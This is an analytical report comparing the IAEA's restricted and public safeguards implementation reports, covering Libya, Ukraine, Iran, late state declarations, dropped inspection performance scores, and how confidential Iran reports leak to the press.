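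The editors also wrote that the agency had cancelled integrated safeguards for Libya. The restricted text differs slightly, with a note that the agency partially implemented them there in 2019. Comparing lists showed outsiders which country had lost the broader conclusion but was a poor guide to what the agency was doing there.

According to Appendix II, inspectors visited neither of Libya's two facilities under safeguards in 2019 and made no short-notice visits under the additional protocol. The footnote leaves this out. Libya did send inventory reports and 23 declarations, and the agency spent an estimated €305,000 on safeguards there. Davenport thought inspectors probably had trouble doing their work because the country's security was unstable. That is plausible, although the footnote does not mention security.

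A state does not lose the broader conclusion just because it goes a year without inspections. According to the same tables, the IAEA carried out no inspections in the Philippines, Viet Nam, Jamaica or Latvia in 2019, though each had at least one facility under safeguards. All four kept the broader conclusion, and the unresolved question about one location seems to be why Libya did not.

Another footnote in Part C makes the Libyan decision look less automatic. In 2019 the agency did not make a planned check of a research reactor and a related assembly in Sevastopol, which held declared nuclear material. Sevastopol is in Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014, and the agency lists the site as Ukraine's. The Secretariat still drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because none of its other information raised a proliferation concern.

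The agency had trouble checking declared material in both countries but reached different conclusions. The difference may well be justified. Ukraine had 39 inspections that year and Libya had none. The footnote on Libya describes a "continued inability" to verify, while the one on Ukraine mentions a single missed check. But the Secretariat does not compare the two cases or explain how much missing access is too much. Someone with only Parts A and B would not know that there were two such cases.

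In 2023 the agency told member states that uranium was missing from a Libyan site, which it did not name, according to Creamer Media's *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member States*. The missing material was about 2.5 tons of natural uranium ore concentrate, and the agency later told members that most of it had been found at the site, Libya Al-Ahrar reported, citing Reuters. This site could be the location in footnote 41, because ore concentrate is the kind of material a state declares under the additional protocol, since ordinary nuclear accounting only begins at a later stage of processing. But the footnote identifies neither the place nor the type of material, so this is a guess.

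### How well states cooperate

Part B briefly describes the problems that Part D covers in full, so it is easy to see what the agency removed.

| Problem | In the published Part B | Only in the restricted Part D |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and declarations | Some states have trouble providing information; 19 had not sent a first inventory or first protocol declaration | 23 states sent no protocol declarations in 2019, and 18 had significant delays |
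| Access to places | Some states have trouble providing access | Three states barred inspectors from parts of declared facilities; five others did not give timely access |
| Visas and inspectors | Some problems with cooperation and logistics | Visa problems in about a tenth of states; about a fifth restricted or delayed the acceptance of inspectors |
| Quality of the accounts | Some problems with technical effectiveness | Signs of bias, poor measurement or poor accounting in 21 areas of facilities; 20 states had limited ability to check their operators' figures |
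| Answers to questions | Some problems with cooperation | The agency had to make extra efforts to get clarification or support from 21 states |

In both versions the agency says that none of this gave rise to a proliferation concern, but the public version omits the numbers that would help readers judge how reassuring that is.

The three states that restricted access said the closed areas contained no nuclear material. The inspectors wanted to confirm this but, without access, could not verify that the facilities held no undeclared nuclear material. The agency settled one case in 2019 and reported significant progress on the others.

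The 21 areas with poor measurements sound more alarming, because the evaluators found statistically significant discrepancies in their accounts, including in material unaccounted for. They attributed these to the quality of the measurements and bookkeeping, and found no indication of diversion. This is reasonable, since a faulty scale can produce a gap in the books year after year. But Part D does not give the size or location of the gaps, so even a government with the full report has to take the explanation largely on trust.

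It is much easier to find out which states failed to send declarations. Part D gives only the total, 23, but Appendix II lists how many declarations the agency received from each state. In the tables for states with comprehensive agreements and protocols, 24 states have a zero. One of these is Benin, whose protocol took effect only in September 2019, so it probably had nothing due yet. The other 23 include Afghanistan, Guatemala, Rwanda and Andorra. Andorra had the broader conclusion despite sending no declarations.

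Most of these are small countries with little or no nuclear material, and the missing declarations probably hid nothing. The problem also persists, which is more worrying. In each of the seven years to 2019, more than 30% of states with additional protocols had trouble with their declarations. Of the 23 that sent no declarations in 2019, 16 had never sent any.

The agency monitors neptunium and americium, two elements that ordinary safeguards do not cover, and it had asked 39 states about their stocks and exports. Part G also names six that had not replied: Armenia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Turkmenistan and Venezuela.

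The agency does name states in public, but usually for what they have or haven't signed. Part B lists the ten treaty parties with no comprehensive agreement in force and the 32 states that still had the old small quantities protocol. It discusses the conduct of only a few countries, chiefly Syria and North Korea, which were already the subject of separate reports. Information about how all the other states treat inspectors stays in the restricted parts.

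### What the secrecy protects

The agency does not explain why it restricts each item, so sorting the items by motive requires judgement. Several could fit in more than one row.

| Restricted detail | What secrecy mainly seems to protect | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with poor measurements | Trade secrets, to a small extent | Could equally spare the operators and their governments embarrassment |
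| Information security, cameras and monitoring equipment | Security | Most of the descriptions are very general |
| Reason for Libya's loss of the broader conclusion | Diplomatic embarrassment | Publicity might also draw attention to poorly guarded material |
| Missed check in Sevastopol | Diplomatic embarrassment | Publication would also invite questions about the agency's own judgement |
| Refused access, visa problems | Diplomatic embarrassment | Little, since Part D names no states |
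| Late declarations, by state | Diplomatic embarrassment | Little |
| Inspections and costs, by state | Diplomatic embarrassment | The figures also let outsiders question how the agency uses its money |
| Laboratory delays, internal faults, staffing | The agency's own performance | Little |

Confidentiality was originally meant to protect trade secrets, but that purpose explains very little of what the agency withheld here. The report contains no production methods or customer lists, and Appendix II gives quantities of nuclear material only for groups of states, not for each state. The closest it comes to commercial information may be the number of accounting entries from each country. Germany sent 131,344 entries on changes in its stocks, which perhaps gives a rough idea of how busy its plants were.

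Group totals can sometimes reveal a lot about a single state. Inspectors made 253 inspections at the three enrichment plants in Iran's group. The other 61 states in the group had only 34 inspections between them across all types of facility, so at least 219 of the enrichment plant inspections must have been in Iran.

The security argument is stronger for some parts of the report than for others. Part E covers the protection of the agency's computers, the monitoring of alarms for suspicious behaviour, and new seals and cameras. Someone trying to break into the agency's systems or defeat its equipment might find a clue there. The number of inspections in each country is less sensitive. A government planning to divert material already knows how often inspectors visit its own plants, and gains little from learning how often they visit other countries. The footnote on Libya is harder to judge,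 because it reveals that inspectors have lost track of some nuclear material in an unstable country, but not what the material is or where to find it.

Most of the omissions seem intended to avoid embarrassing governments. That may be reasonable, because inspectors depend on officials to issue visas, unlock doors and correct mistakes, and officials may be more willing to help if a late form doesn't become a news story. The report offers mixed evidence on whether this discretion works. The agency made progress in all three disputes over closed areas without publicly naming anyone, but it made little progress on late declarations after seven years of similar discretion.

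The figures for individual states could also lead to arguments about fairness. Japan cost the agency an estimated €20.3 million in 2019 and Iran €18.2 million, together almost a third of the spending it could assign to particular states. Canada came next at €11.9 million, while many of the smallest countries cost €26,000 each. Japan had 125 facilities under safeguards and Iran 21, so the agency spent roughly five times as much per facility in Iran. A further €4.1 million from voluntary contributions went to monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 deal. The agency also carried out 432 inspections in Iran, a fifth of the world total.

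Iran could cite these numbers as proof either of unfair treatment or of unusual openness, and it chose openness. According to Davenport, Iran's ambassador to the agency said publicly on 6 May 2020, about a week after the restricted report came out, that it highlighted Tehran's cooperation. The agency had not yet published any of the report, but confidentiality did not stop Iran from mentioning the parts that suited it.

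The case for restriction is weakest for information about the agency's own performance. The median time from collecting a sample to finishing its evaluation was 139 days for swipe samples and 113 days for uranium samples. The safeguards department had 149 internal reports on faults in quality, safety or security that were open at the start of 2019 or opened during the year, and it closed 80 of them. Women made up 20% of its inspectors. The United States provided 68% of the year's €28 million in voluntary funding for safeguards.

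The agency did not learn any of this by inspecting a state, so the secrecy clauses in safeguards agreements seem not to apply. The governments that pay for the inspections, and their taxpayers, have an interest in the figures. Publishing them might encourage critics, or show a state roughly how long it has before the results of a sample come back. But the agency could withhold the sensitive figures and publish the rest of the chapter.

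The full text also lets readers check what others write about it. Davenport's article, one of the most detailed public accounts, says the agency's Iran team had 269 inspectors. In Part F, that figure is the total for the Iran office and all the operations divisions. The mistake makes the Iran team look far larger than it was, and a reader with only the public statement would struggle to spot it.

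Even the full report does not name the three states that closed parts of their facilities to inspectors, although the Secretariat wrote it for governments, including those on the Board. The Secretariat may have expected the names to leak, or thought the disputes would be easier to settle without them. A Board member who wanted to press those states for access would first have had to ask the Secretariat who they were.

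## Can an outsider judge the public conclusion without the restricted detail?

In June 2013 someone leaked the full Safeguards Implementation Report for 2012 to news agencies, about a day after the Board meeting opened. Bloomberg reported on it on 5 June and Reuters on 7 June, according to Hibbs. In the report, the Secretariat had given an unusually full account of how slowly states answer its requests. Two nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment drew different lessons from that account.

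### The late reports of 2012

In 2012, 22 states sent none of the declarations due under their additional protocols, and 16 of those had never sent even their first. Another 24 left out some declarations, and 53 sent some late.

Most commentators concentrated on these figures. Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, thought they were missing a more important group: states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol. Four of these states had sent accounting reports more than 40 days late.

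| State | Reports more than 40 days late | Share of the reports it owed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More than 180 | 18% |
| Egypt | 20 | 4% |
| Thailand | 16 | 81% |
| Syria | 2 | 100% |

These numbers are easy to misread. Brazil had by far the most late reports, but it owed about 1,000. Syria owed only two reports, and both were late.

The Secretariat also wrote that it could not get timely answers from 71 states when it asked for information or clarification. It did not say how late the answers were or how important the questions were.

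Goldschmidt worried more about access than about paperwork. Several states had delayed inspectors, limited their activities, restricted or refused environmental sampling, or kept them out of places they had asked to see. He considered such obstruction by far the most important sign that a state might be hiding something, unless the state had a reasonable excuse, such as a temporary safety problem. North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria had all behaved this way before they were found non-compliant.

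These examples show that states with something to hide tend to obstruct inspectors. To learn whether states that obstruct inspectors usually have something to hide, one would also need to know how many states refused access and turned out to be innocent. Nobody outside the Secretariat can count them, because the report for 2012 refers only to "several States" and doesn't name them.

### Should the agency name them?

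Goldschmidt proposed that the Secretariat name in the annual report any state that had deliberately and without good reason delayed access or sampling. He also proposed that if the Department of Safeguards judged that a state's problems might indicate undeclared nuclear material or activities, it should name the state, "possibly even" in the public part. The state would then know that other governments took the matter seriously and that it had to correct the problem quickly.

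Goldschmidt also wanted the Board to ask for reports on whether national nuclear authorities were competent and independent, starting with states that had previously failed to report material. Egypt was the main example. The Secretariat had told the Board in 2005 that Egypt had repeatedly failed to report on time, and in 2008 it wrote that the Egyptian authority lacked the power to control all the country's nuclear material. The late reports of 2012 suggested that Egypt might still not have fixed this.

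Two weeks earlier, Hibbs had given reasons to be careful. Nearly all of the 71 states were developing countries with very few declared nuclear activities, and none had an advanced fuel cycle. Some developed countries, including Denmark, Ireland and Portugal, had also missed deadlines, and Monaco had missed many. Hibbs did not think any of this showed cheating. Many of these governments did not understand their obligations, gave them a low priority or lacked the staff, so the agency needed to help them.

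The reaction to the leak supported Hibbs's caution. People on Twitter claimed that nearly half of all nations were "not complying" with the agency. Someone compared the 1,356 days that inspectors had spent in Iran with the 180 in France, but France is a nuclear-weapon state, where the agency checks only some of the plants. Someone else said it showed bias that Iran alone received 11% of the year's inspections when 45% of member states had also been late. Hibbs himself added to the confusion when he told Reuters that states "are always trying to see what they can get away with". Two days later he admitted that the remark had been very misleading without its context.

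Hibbs explained that people had mixed up two parts of the report. In one, the Secretariat gives its conclusions about whether states kept nuclear material in peaceful use, and in the other it evaluates how well states and inspectors did their jobs. A state can do badly in the evaluation without having diverted any nuclear material.

This is a good argument against publishing an unexplained list of states that report late. It is less convincing against naming states that refuse access, because a staff shortage doesn't explain why a government would stop an inspector from taking a swipe sample. A better objection to naming them is that the agency would be publishing a suspicion, and the state might respond by cooperating even less. The model agreement's limits on what the agency may publish would be another obstacle.

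These objections are weak against Goldschmidt's first proposal, which was to name states in the restricted report. The rules allow the Secretariat to give the Board the information it needs, and governments can hardly press a state for access if they don't know which state it is. Yet the Secretariat did not name the states that restricted access in 2019. Discretion also did little to reduce late paperwork, since the figures for missing protocol declarations were almost the same in 2019 as in 2012.

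### The inspection scores that disappeared

Governments that receive the full report have also lost information over the years. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017) compared the annual reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 and showed that the Secretariat had gradually stopped telling member states whether inspectors had met their own goals. Olli Heinonen had run the agency's Department of Safeguards and was by then at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

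In 2000 the Secretariat scored plants against two goals:

- **Quantity:** inspectors had to do enough to conclude that nobody had diverted a "significant quantity" of material, roughly what a first bomb would need, over an accounting period that usually lasted a year.
- **Timeliness:** inspectors had to check often enough during the year to conclude that nobody had abruptly diverted material.

Inspectors could meet each goal fully, partially or not at all. For example, they partially met the quantity goal if they covered the most likely ways of diverting material but not all the others.

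By 2010 the Secretariat had replaced the two scores with a single count of plants where inspectors had met their "objectives", and by 2015 it gave no scores at all.

| Type of plant | 2000: quantity goal fully met | 2000: timeliness goal fully met | 2010: objectives met | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 86% | 85% | 178 of 194 | Not given |
| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 | Not given |
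| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 14 | Not given |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 41 of 52 | Not given |
| Other | 109 of 119 | 105 of 119 | 218 of 235 | Not given |

The 2010 column adds together the four groups of states that Heinonen lists separately. The plants and the standards changed between the two years, so the table can't show whether inspections got better or worse.

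By 2010 the Secretariat had also dropped its separate score for the most dangerous material. In 2000, 58 of the plants it evaluated held "un-irradiated direct-use" material, such as highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. This material can go into a weapon without further enrichment, and it is not mixed with the intensely radioactive waste in spent fuel. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 93% of these plants. By 2010 the Secretariat had also dropped its detailed analysis of each failure, which it had written in 2000 without naming the plant or the country.

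Heinonen stresses that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion. The Secretariat would look into the reasons, ask the state to correct the problem and judge whether the failure was serious enough to affect its conclusion. But governments could use the scores to ask awkward questions. In 2010, inspectors missed their objectives at 8 of the 31 conversion and fuel plants evaluated in states with the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards. The Secretariat had nevertheless concluded that all nuclear material in each of those states remained in peaceful activities. It may have had good reasons, which a member of the Board could have asked it to explain.

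The IAEA's 2015 report contains many figures on the agency's effort. At enrichment plants in states without an additional protocol, the agency carried out 249 inspections in 2015, up from 73 in 2010, and inspectors' working days rose from 433 to 1,707. The agency was clearly working much harder, but governments could not tell from these figures whether it was achieving its goals.

### Does the new method explain the change?

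The Secretariat used to apply the same criteria to every plant of a given type, which made it easy to score them all on one scale. It now plans inspections for each state as a whole. Heinonen accepts that this shift explains some of the changes in the report.

The IAEA described the latest version of the method in August 2025. Analysts first estimate how long each route to a bomb would take the state. The agency then sets higher detection goals for the quick routes and for those that use the most sensitive material. It also sets a performance target for each step on a route, and staff choose the inspections that will meet it.

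Under this system, two identical reactors in different countries may need different numbers of visits. If the agency still scored them against the old checklist, one could look neglected even though inspectors had done everything in the plan. This is a reasonable argument for dropping the old scores.

It doesn't explain why the Secretariat gave governments nothing in their place. According to Heinonen, the guidelines for integrated safeguards still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for each plant and state, so the Secretariat had results to report. The newer method also has performance targets, and the agency calls the method's results "consistent, well documented, and reproducible". The agency could presumably count how many states in each group had met their targets.

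The agency could object that a government would learn from the results where inspectors were weakest. That is a strong reason not to publish scores for individual states, but a weak one for withholding a total for the 75 states with the broader conclusion. A total for a small group would need more care, because one state may own most of the group's plants.

The agency has also been slow to extend the newest method. By mid-2025 it had used the method for 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the method for states without an additional protocol, such as Iran, where it has the least access and governments have the most reason to ask how well the inspections work.

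### "31 States, including Iran"

On 3 June 2025, nine days before the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran quoted the annual report for 2024 in its defence. The Secretariat had concluded that declared nuclear material in 31 states, including Iran, remained in peaceful activities. Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA argued that the agency had found no diversion and was reviving old allegations under political pressure.

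Iran was right about the conclusion, which the IAEA's public summary of the year's results gives without naming Iran. But it covered only declared material. The Board's finding was about Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations, as the Board recalled a year later in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Similarly, an auditor can confirm that all the money in a company's disclosed accounts is in the bank, while the company refuses to explain payments from an account it never disclosed.

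The evidence behind the two findings also came from different periods. The annual conclusion covered 2024. The Board relied on the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), in which the Director General assessed that three locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had not given technically credible explanations for what inspectors found. The agency also said in that document, as Iran pointed out, that it had no credible indications that such a programme was still running. Iran blamed sabotage for the uranium traces at Varamin and Turquzabad, and argued that the Board had closed the question of its past activities in 2015.

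*IAEA's Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (2025), a blog post, condenses what the agency published about Iran in that year's background section. One of the unresolved issues was a discrepancy between the amount of uranium Iran had declared at a facility and the amount inspectors had verified there. This sounds like a problem with declared material, yet the Secretariat still concluded that declared material had remained in peaceful use, and the published summary doesn't explain why. The most likely explanation is that the doubt was about Iran's original declaration. Iran says the uranium had been under agency seal since 2003, so any missing material probably disappeared before then.

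The background section was otherwise very informative about Iran. The agency wrote that it could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran resolved the outstanding issues. Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which affected checks at enrichment plants, and it later rejected four proposed inspectors. The agency had also lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges. Anyone who read these paragraphs would have known that the sentence about 31 states meant little for Iran.

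A reader could learn much less about most of the other 30. The agency had no additional protocol in any of them, so it could not rule out undeclared material there either. In its 2015 report, the Secretariat gave the standard conclusion for 52 states without protocols, then added that for Iran it could not extend that conclusion to all nuclear material. An earlier post on the Arms Control Law blog, *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2016), objects to this as discriminatory. The Secretariat had specific unanswered questions about Iran, which justified a warning. But the same limit applied to the other 51 states, and a reader who saw only Iran singled out might have assumed that the agency had checked the rest for undeclared material.

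### Iran's figures from the restricted report

Iran also quoted figures to show how much it cooperated. Judging by the layout of the report for 2019, most of them came from parts the agency does not publish.

| What Iran quoted for 2024 | Was it officially public? |
|---|---|
| Declared material in 31 states remained in peaceful activities | Yes, once the agency had published the Safeguards Statement |
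| Iran had 21 of the 100 facilities in its group of states | Partly; the ordinary annual report lists facilities by state |
| 493 of the group's 682 inspections were in Iran | No |
| 144 of 224 checks on plant designs were in Iran | No |
| 1,260 of 1,895 inspector-days were in Iran | No |
| €22.6 million of a €38.9 million budget went on Iran | No |
| 125 inspectors worked in the agency's Iran office, out of 274 | No |

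On 3 June even the conclusion about 31 states was still restricted, because the Board normally authorises the Statement's release at its June meeting, which it had not yet held. That day the agency circulated Iran's note as a public information circular, so figures that the agency would not publish itself appeared in a document with its logo and reference number.

The note contains at least one serious mistake. Iran describes the €38.9 million as the agency's regular budget for 2024, which would mean more than half of the budget went on Iran. This can't be right, because the agency spent almost that much on Japan and Iran alone in 2019. The figure is almost certainly the total for states without additional protocols. The 274 inspectors are probably a misreading too. Iran says they belong to the "operational divisions and the verification office", but the matching 2019 figure covered the Iran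 office and all the divisions that inspect other countries.

Someone with only the public documents would have struggled to spot either error. If the agency published inspections and costs by state every year, Iran could still choose the numbers that suited it, but journalists could check those numbers in a few minutes.

Iran's main inference, that so much inspection could only signify "constructive and comprehensive cooperation", is also doubtful. Iran did have to let the inspectors in, but the agency also had to inspect often because Iran ran enrichment plants and stored highly enriched uranium. During 2024 the agency tightened its checks at those plants because Iran was expanding production. The 493 inspections of declared plants are also not evidence of what happened at Turquzabad.

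### When the agency draws no conclusion

The agency can also decline to draw a conclusion. It did this for 15 states in its Statement for 2024 because they still had small quantities protocols with the original wording. According to a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, the number of states without an additional protocol that received a conclusion fell from 45 for 2023 to 31 for 2024. The other 14 received none, and neither did one state with an additional protocol.

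Inspectors had not discovered anything new in these countries. The Board had already decided in 2005 that the original protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system, but the Secretariat kept concluding for nearly two more decades that declared material in these states remained in peaceful activities. For 2023 it drew the same conclusion about Iran, where it inspected constantly, and about states it had no right to inspect.

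An attentive outsider could have noticed this without a leak, since the agency published the names of the states with old protocols. But most people who read only the conclusion would have assumed the agency had done some checking to support it.

The new policy also puts public pressure on states without any accusation of wrongdoing, which avoids one of the objections to Goldschmidt's proposals. Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone updated their protocols in 2024, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave theirs up. The agency had been asking states to do one or the other since 2005, so the threat of losing a conclusion may not be why they acted.

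### Iran and Ukraine in the report for 2025

For 2025 the Secretariat could not give Iran even the limited conclusion about declared material. Inspectors had not seen the highly enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA (2026) later told the Board that it had written to Iran on 29 January 2026, warning that it could not conclude there had been no diversion without reports on the damaged plants and access to verify them. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

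The Board discussed the annual report in June 2026 and noted, in a resolution of 10 June, that the agency was "unable to draw a conclusion regarding previously declared nuclear material in Iran" that inspectors could not verify, including a large stock of highly enriched uranium. The European Union said the gap covered material "previously declared at several of Iran's nuclear facilities", which suggests that the Secretariat did draw a conclusion for some of the country's plants. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna called these "key nuclear facilities" and asked the agency to publish the Statement and background section as usual.

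The agency did not know where the uranium was, so it could not say whether Iran had diverted it. The Board adopted the resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, and reiterated that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion to weapons. The Board made the resolution public the same day, so outsiders did not need a leak to learn the annual report's most important finding.

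Ukraine is harder for an outsider to judge. The European Union said the agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. But the agency drew the more limited conclusion for 2025 and found no indications of a proliferation concern. Inspectors were unable to check some declared material in both Iran and Ukraine, yet the Secretariat withheld the limited conclusion only for material in Iran.

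There are sensible reasons to treat Ukraine and Iran differently. Ukraine was cooperating and Iran was not, and the material in Iran included enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if enriched further. But neither the European Union nor Australia said how much material inspectors couldn't reach in Ukraine, what kind it was or how long they had gone without seeing it. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell whether the agency applied the same standard to both countries.

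## How do confidential Iran reports reach the press?

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Secretariat sent member states its quarterly report on Iran for a Board meeting the following week. By 10:24 that morning, Vienna time, the Italian magazine Internazionale had posted Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which quoted several passages from a copy that Reuters had "seen". The Associated Press also had a copy, and Newsday posted the AP story (Liechtenstein, 2026) at 11:13. Iran publicly criticised the report on Sunday, and the four Western powers pressed Iran about it at the Board meeting on Thursday.

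Usually, governments get the quarterly reports on Iran in confidence, reporters quote them within hours, and the Board publishes the full text about a week later. Leaks of other agency documents are rarer and often more serious, because some of those documents were never meant for publication.

### The first few days

If the Secretariat posted the November report when its offices opened, Reuters had perhaps an hour or two to get a copy, write the story and have two editors check it. Someone may also have given reporters the text before the official posting.

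The two news agencies chose different passages from the report. Reuters led with the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in June 2025 but never let inspectors visit. AP led with Iran's refusal to discuss the return of inspectors while the US president was threatening further attacks, and also described an Iranian letter that Reuters left out. Each agency therefore probably had the whole report rather than selected extracts, although one source could have sent both the same file.

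Reuters also had help from people who knew the subject. The IAEA wrote that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location. Diplomats had told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network there, but "a senior diplomat" said its location was still unknown.

*Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports a complaint by Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei. He said the IAEA had admitted that the attacks disrupted its work but had not named "military aggression" as the main cause. Xinhua relied on Reuters for the contents of the IAEA's report, even though Chinese diplomats in Vienna can open it. Many people who read about a restricted report are getting its contents from one or two wire stories.

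Murphy reported that the four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board on 19 November. By then, the main facts behind the accusation had been in the news for six days.

### From leak to official release

The report of 4 June 2026 followed the same path. AP saw it the day it went out, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), and so did the French agency AFP. On 9 June the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows nuclear programmes, published *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). It examined this report and a second one from 4 June in detail, a day before either was officially public.

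The institute has sometimes posted the restricted text itself. In November 2011 it published on its website the agency's long report on possible weapons work in Iran, the same day member states received it. Reporters and other researchers could then read the whole document rather than a few quotations.

On 10 June 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States gave the Board a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They ended it by taking note of two reports and asking "that they be made public". The Board agreed that day and also adopted its resolution on Iran.

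This request is a standard formula, and governments don't always take much care over it. In the *U.S. Statement* (2025) of 10 September, the American delegate thanked the Director General for a report dated 3 September and asked the Board to publish it, but the statement gives the document number of the 31 May report, almost certainly by mistake.

After the Board agrees to derestrict a report, the IAEA posts it on its website with the original marking still in place. The first page of the June report therefore has both "For official use only" and a stamp with the date the Board derestricted it.

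The gap between issue and release depends mainly on when the Board meets:

| Report sent to member states | Board made it public | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 8 days |
| 27 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 5 days |
| 4 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 6 days |

A leak therefore lets the public see a report only about a week early, but governments spend that week deciding what to say and how to vote. If nobody had leaked the June report, outsiders would not have seen the full evidence until the day the Board acted on it.

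The Secretariat knows that the Board will probably publish a quarterly report within days, so it has good reason to leave out anything that would do lasting harm. For example, it repeatedly cites "commercially-available satellite imagery" for what it saw from above, which reveals nothing about any government's satellites. Some details are still sensitive when a report is issued. The IAEA wrote in its report of 12 November 2025 that inspectors were travelling to Iran that day to visit the nuclear centre at Isfahan. This disclosed the movements of staff in a country that had recently been bombed, although the information was harmless a week later.

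### The report of 27 February 2026

The timing mattered more in February, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran the day after the report came out. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) and the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026) both described the contents on Friday 27 February. The Board released the full text on 4 March, the fifth day of fighting.

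The report contained the kind of information that there is usually good reason to keep secret. According to Reuters, the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the Isfahan tunnels. The agency had also seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance.

The leak probably made little military difference. The United States and Israel are members of the agency, so they could read the report without Reuters, and they have their own satellites. The leak could have helped people without access, such as an armed group inside Iran, but the Board published the same sentences five days later. If the location was too dangerous to publish, the Secretariat should have left it out or the Board should have kept the report restricted.

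Reporters working from a long technical document on a deadline can also blur its findings. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), stamped 16:40 Vienna time, reported that Iran was conducting "regular and unexplained activity at bombed uranium-enrichment sites". In its account of recent developments, the IAEA used "regular" for the vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels. It had also seen activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants, but it did not call that activity regular and could not confirm its purpose. Bloomberg seems to have combined the two observations. The difference is small, but it could have affected how urgent the threat looked just before a war, and most readers could not check it until the war had begun.

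AP's story of 4 June has a similar problem. AP reported that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. In the report, the agency gave this figure as an estimate for 13 June 2025 and wrote that it could not say what the stockpile's current size or location was. AP quoted that warning too, so a careful reader could have noticed the conflict.

### When Iran described the report first

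The report of 31 May 2025 was unusual because the Board had specifically requested it. In November 2024, its members asked for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material, due by spring. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) opens by citing this request.

News outlets had the report at once. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog* quoted its finding that three sites had been part of a secret programme, and included a response from the Israeli prime minister's office, which called on the world to "act now to stop Iran". On 6 June, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) wrote in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the agency had "released" the report on 31 May, although it had not officially done so. People who work with these reports every quarter may have stopped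 noticing the difference between a leak and an official release.

Iran itself disclosed a good deal in its public note of 3 June, in which its Permanent Mission to the IAEA answered the restricted report section by section, often by paragraph number. Iran had to repeat many of the accusations to reject them. Anyone could learn from the note that the agency suspected Iran of running a small undeclared plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003, and had raised questions about a uranium metal disc and explosively driven neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian. Iran also mentioned that nine of the report's 22 pages were about four old locations.

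A government's official reply can disclose much of a restricted report even if no one leaks the report itself. Iran was entitled to defend itself and could hardly have left the news stories unanswered for two weeks, but its note makes it harder to claim that only Iran's opponents break confidentiality.

### Leaks of other documents

A leaked quarterly report tells the public something early. Some other leaks disclosed things that the agency would otherwise have kept secret for good.

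| Kind of document | Example | Who normally had access | Was publication likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | 4 June 2026 | All member states | Yes, within about a week |
| Full annual report | The report for 2015, on a law blog | All member states | No, apart from the Statement and background |
| Short notice between Board meetings | Centrifuges at Natanz, December 2020 | All member states | Possibly, at a later Board meeting |
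| Unfinished internal assessment | Possible weapons work in Iran, 2009 | Secretariat staff, perhaps a few governments | No |
| Arrangement between Iran and the agency | Draft on sampling at Parchin, 2015 | Iran, Secretariat staff and a few negotiators | No |
| Inspection files | Agency documents found in Iran's possession | Secretariat staff | No |

The Arms Control Law blog posted the IAEA's full annual safeguards report for 2015 in October 2016. The post, *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, says the report came "from a party in Vienna in the interests of transparency" and that the blogger had been meaning to post it "for a while". The blogger thought the agency was treating Iran unfairly, but it is unclear whether the source chose the blog for that reason.

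This kind of leak affects more countries than a leaked report on Iran does, though mostly by embarrassing them. The blog's readers also got a complete document that they could check line by line, which the Iran leaks rarely provide.

The agency's short confidential notices to member states can leak almost immediately. On 2 December 2020 Iran wrote to the agency that it planned to install three more cascades, or linked groups, of advanced centrifuges at its underground enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency notified member states, Reuters reported the notice on 4 December, and Iran protested.

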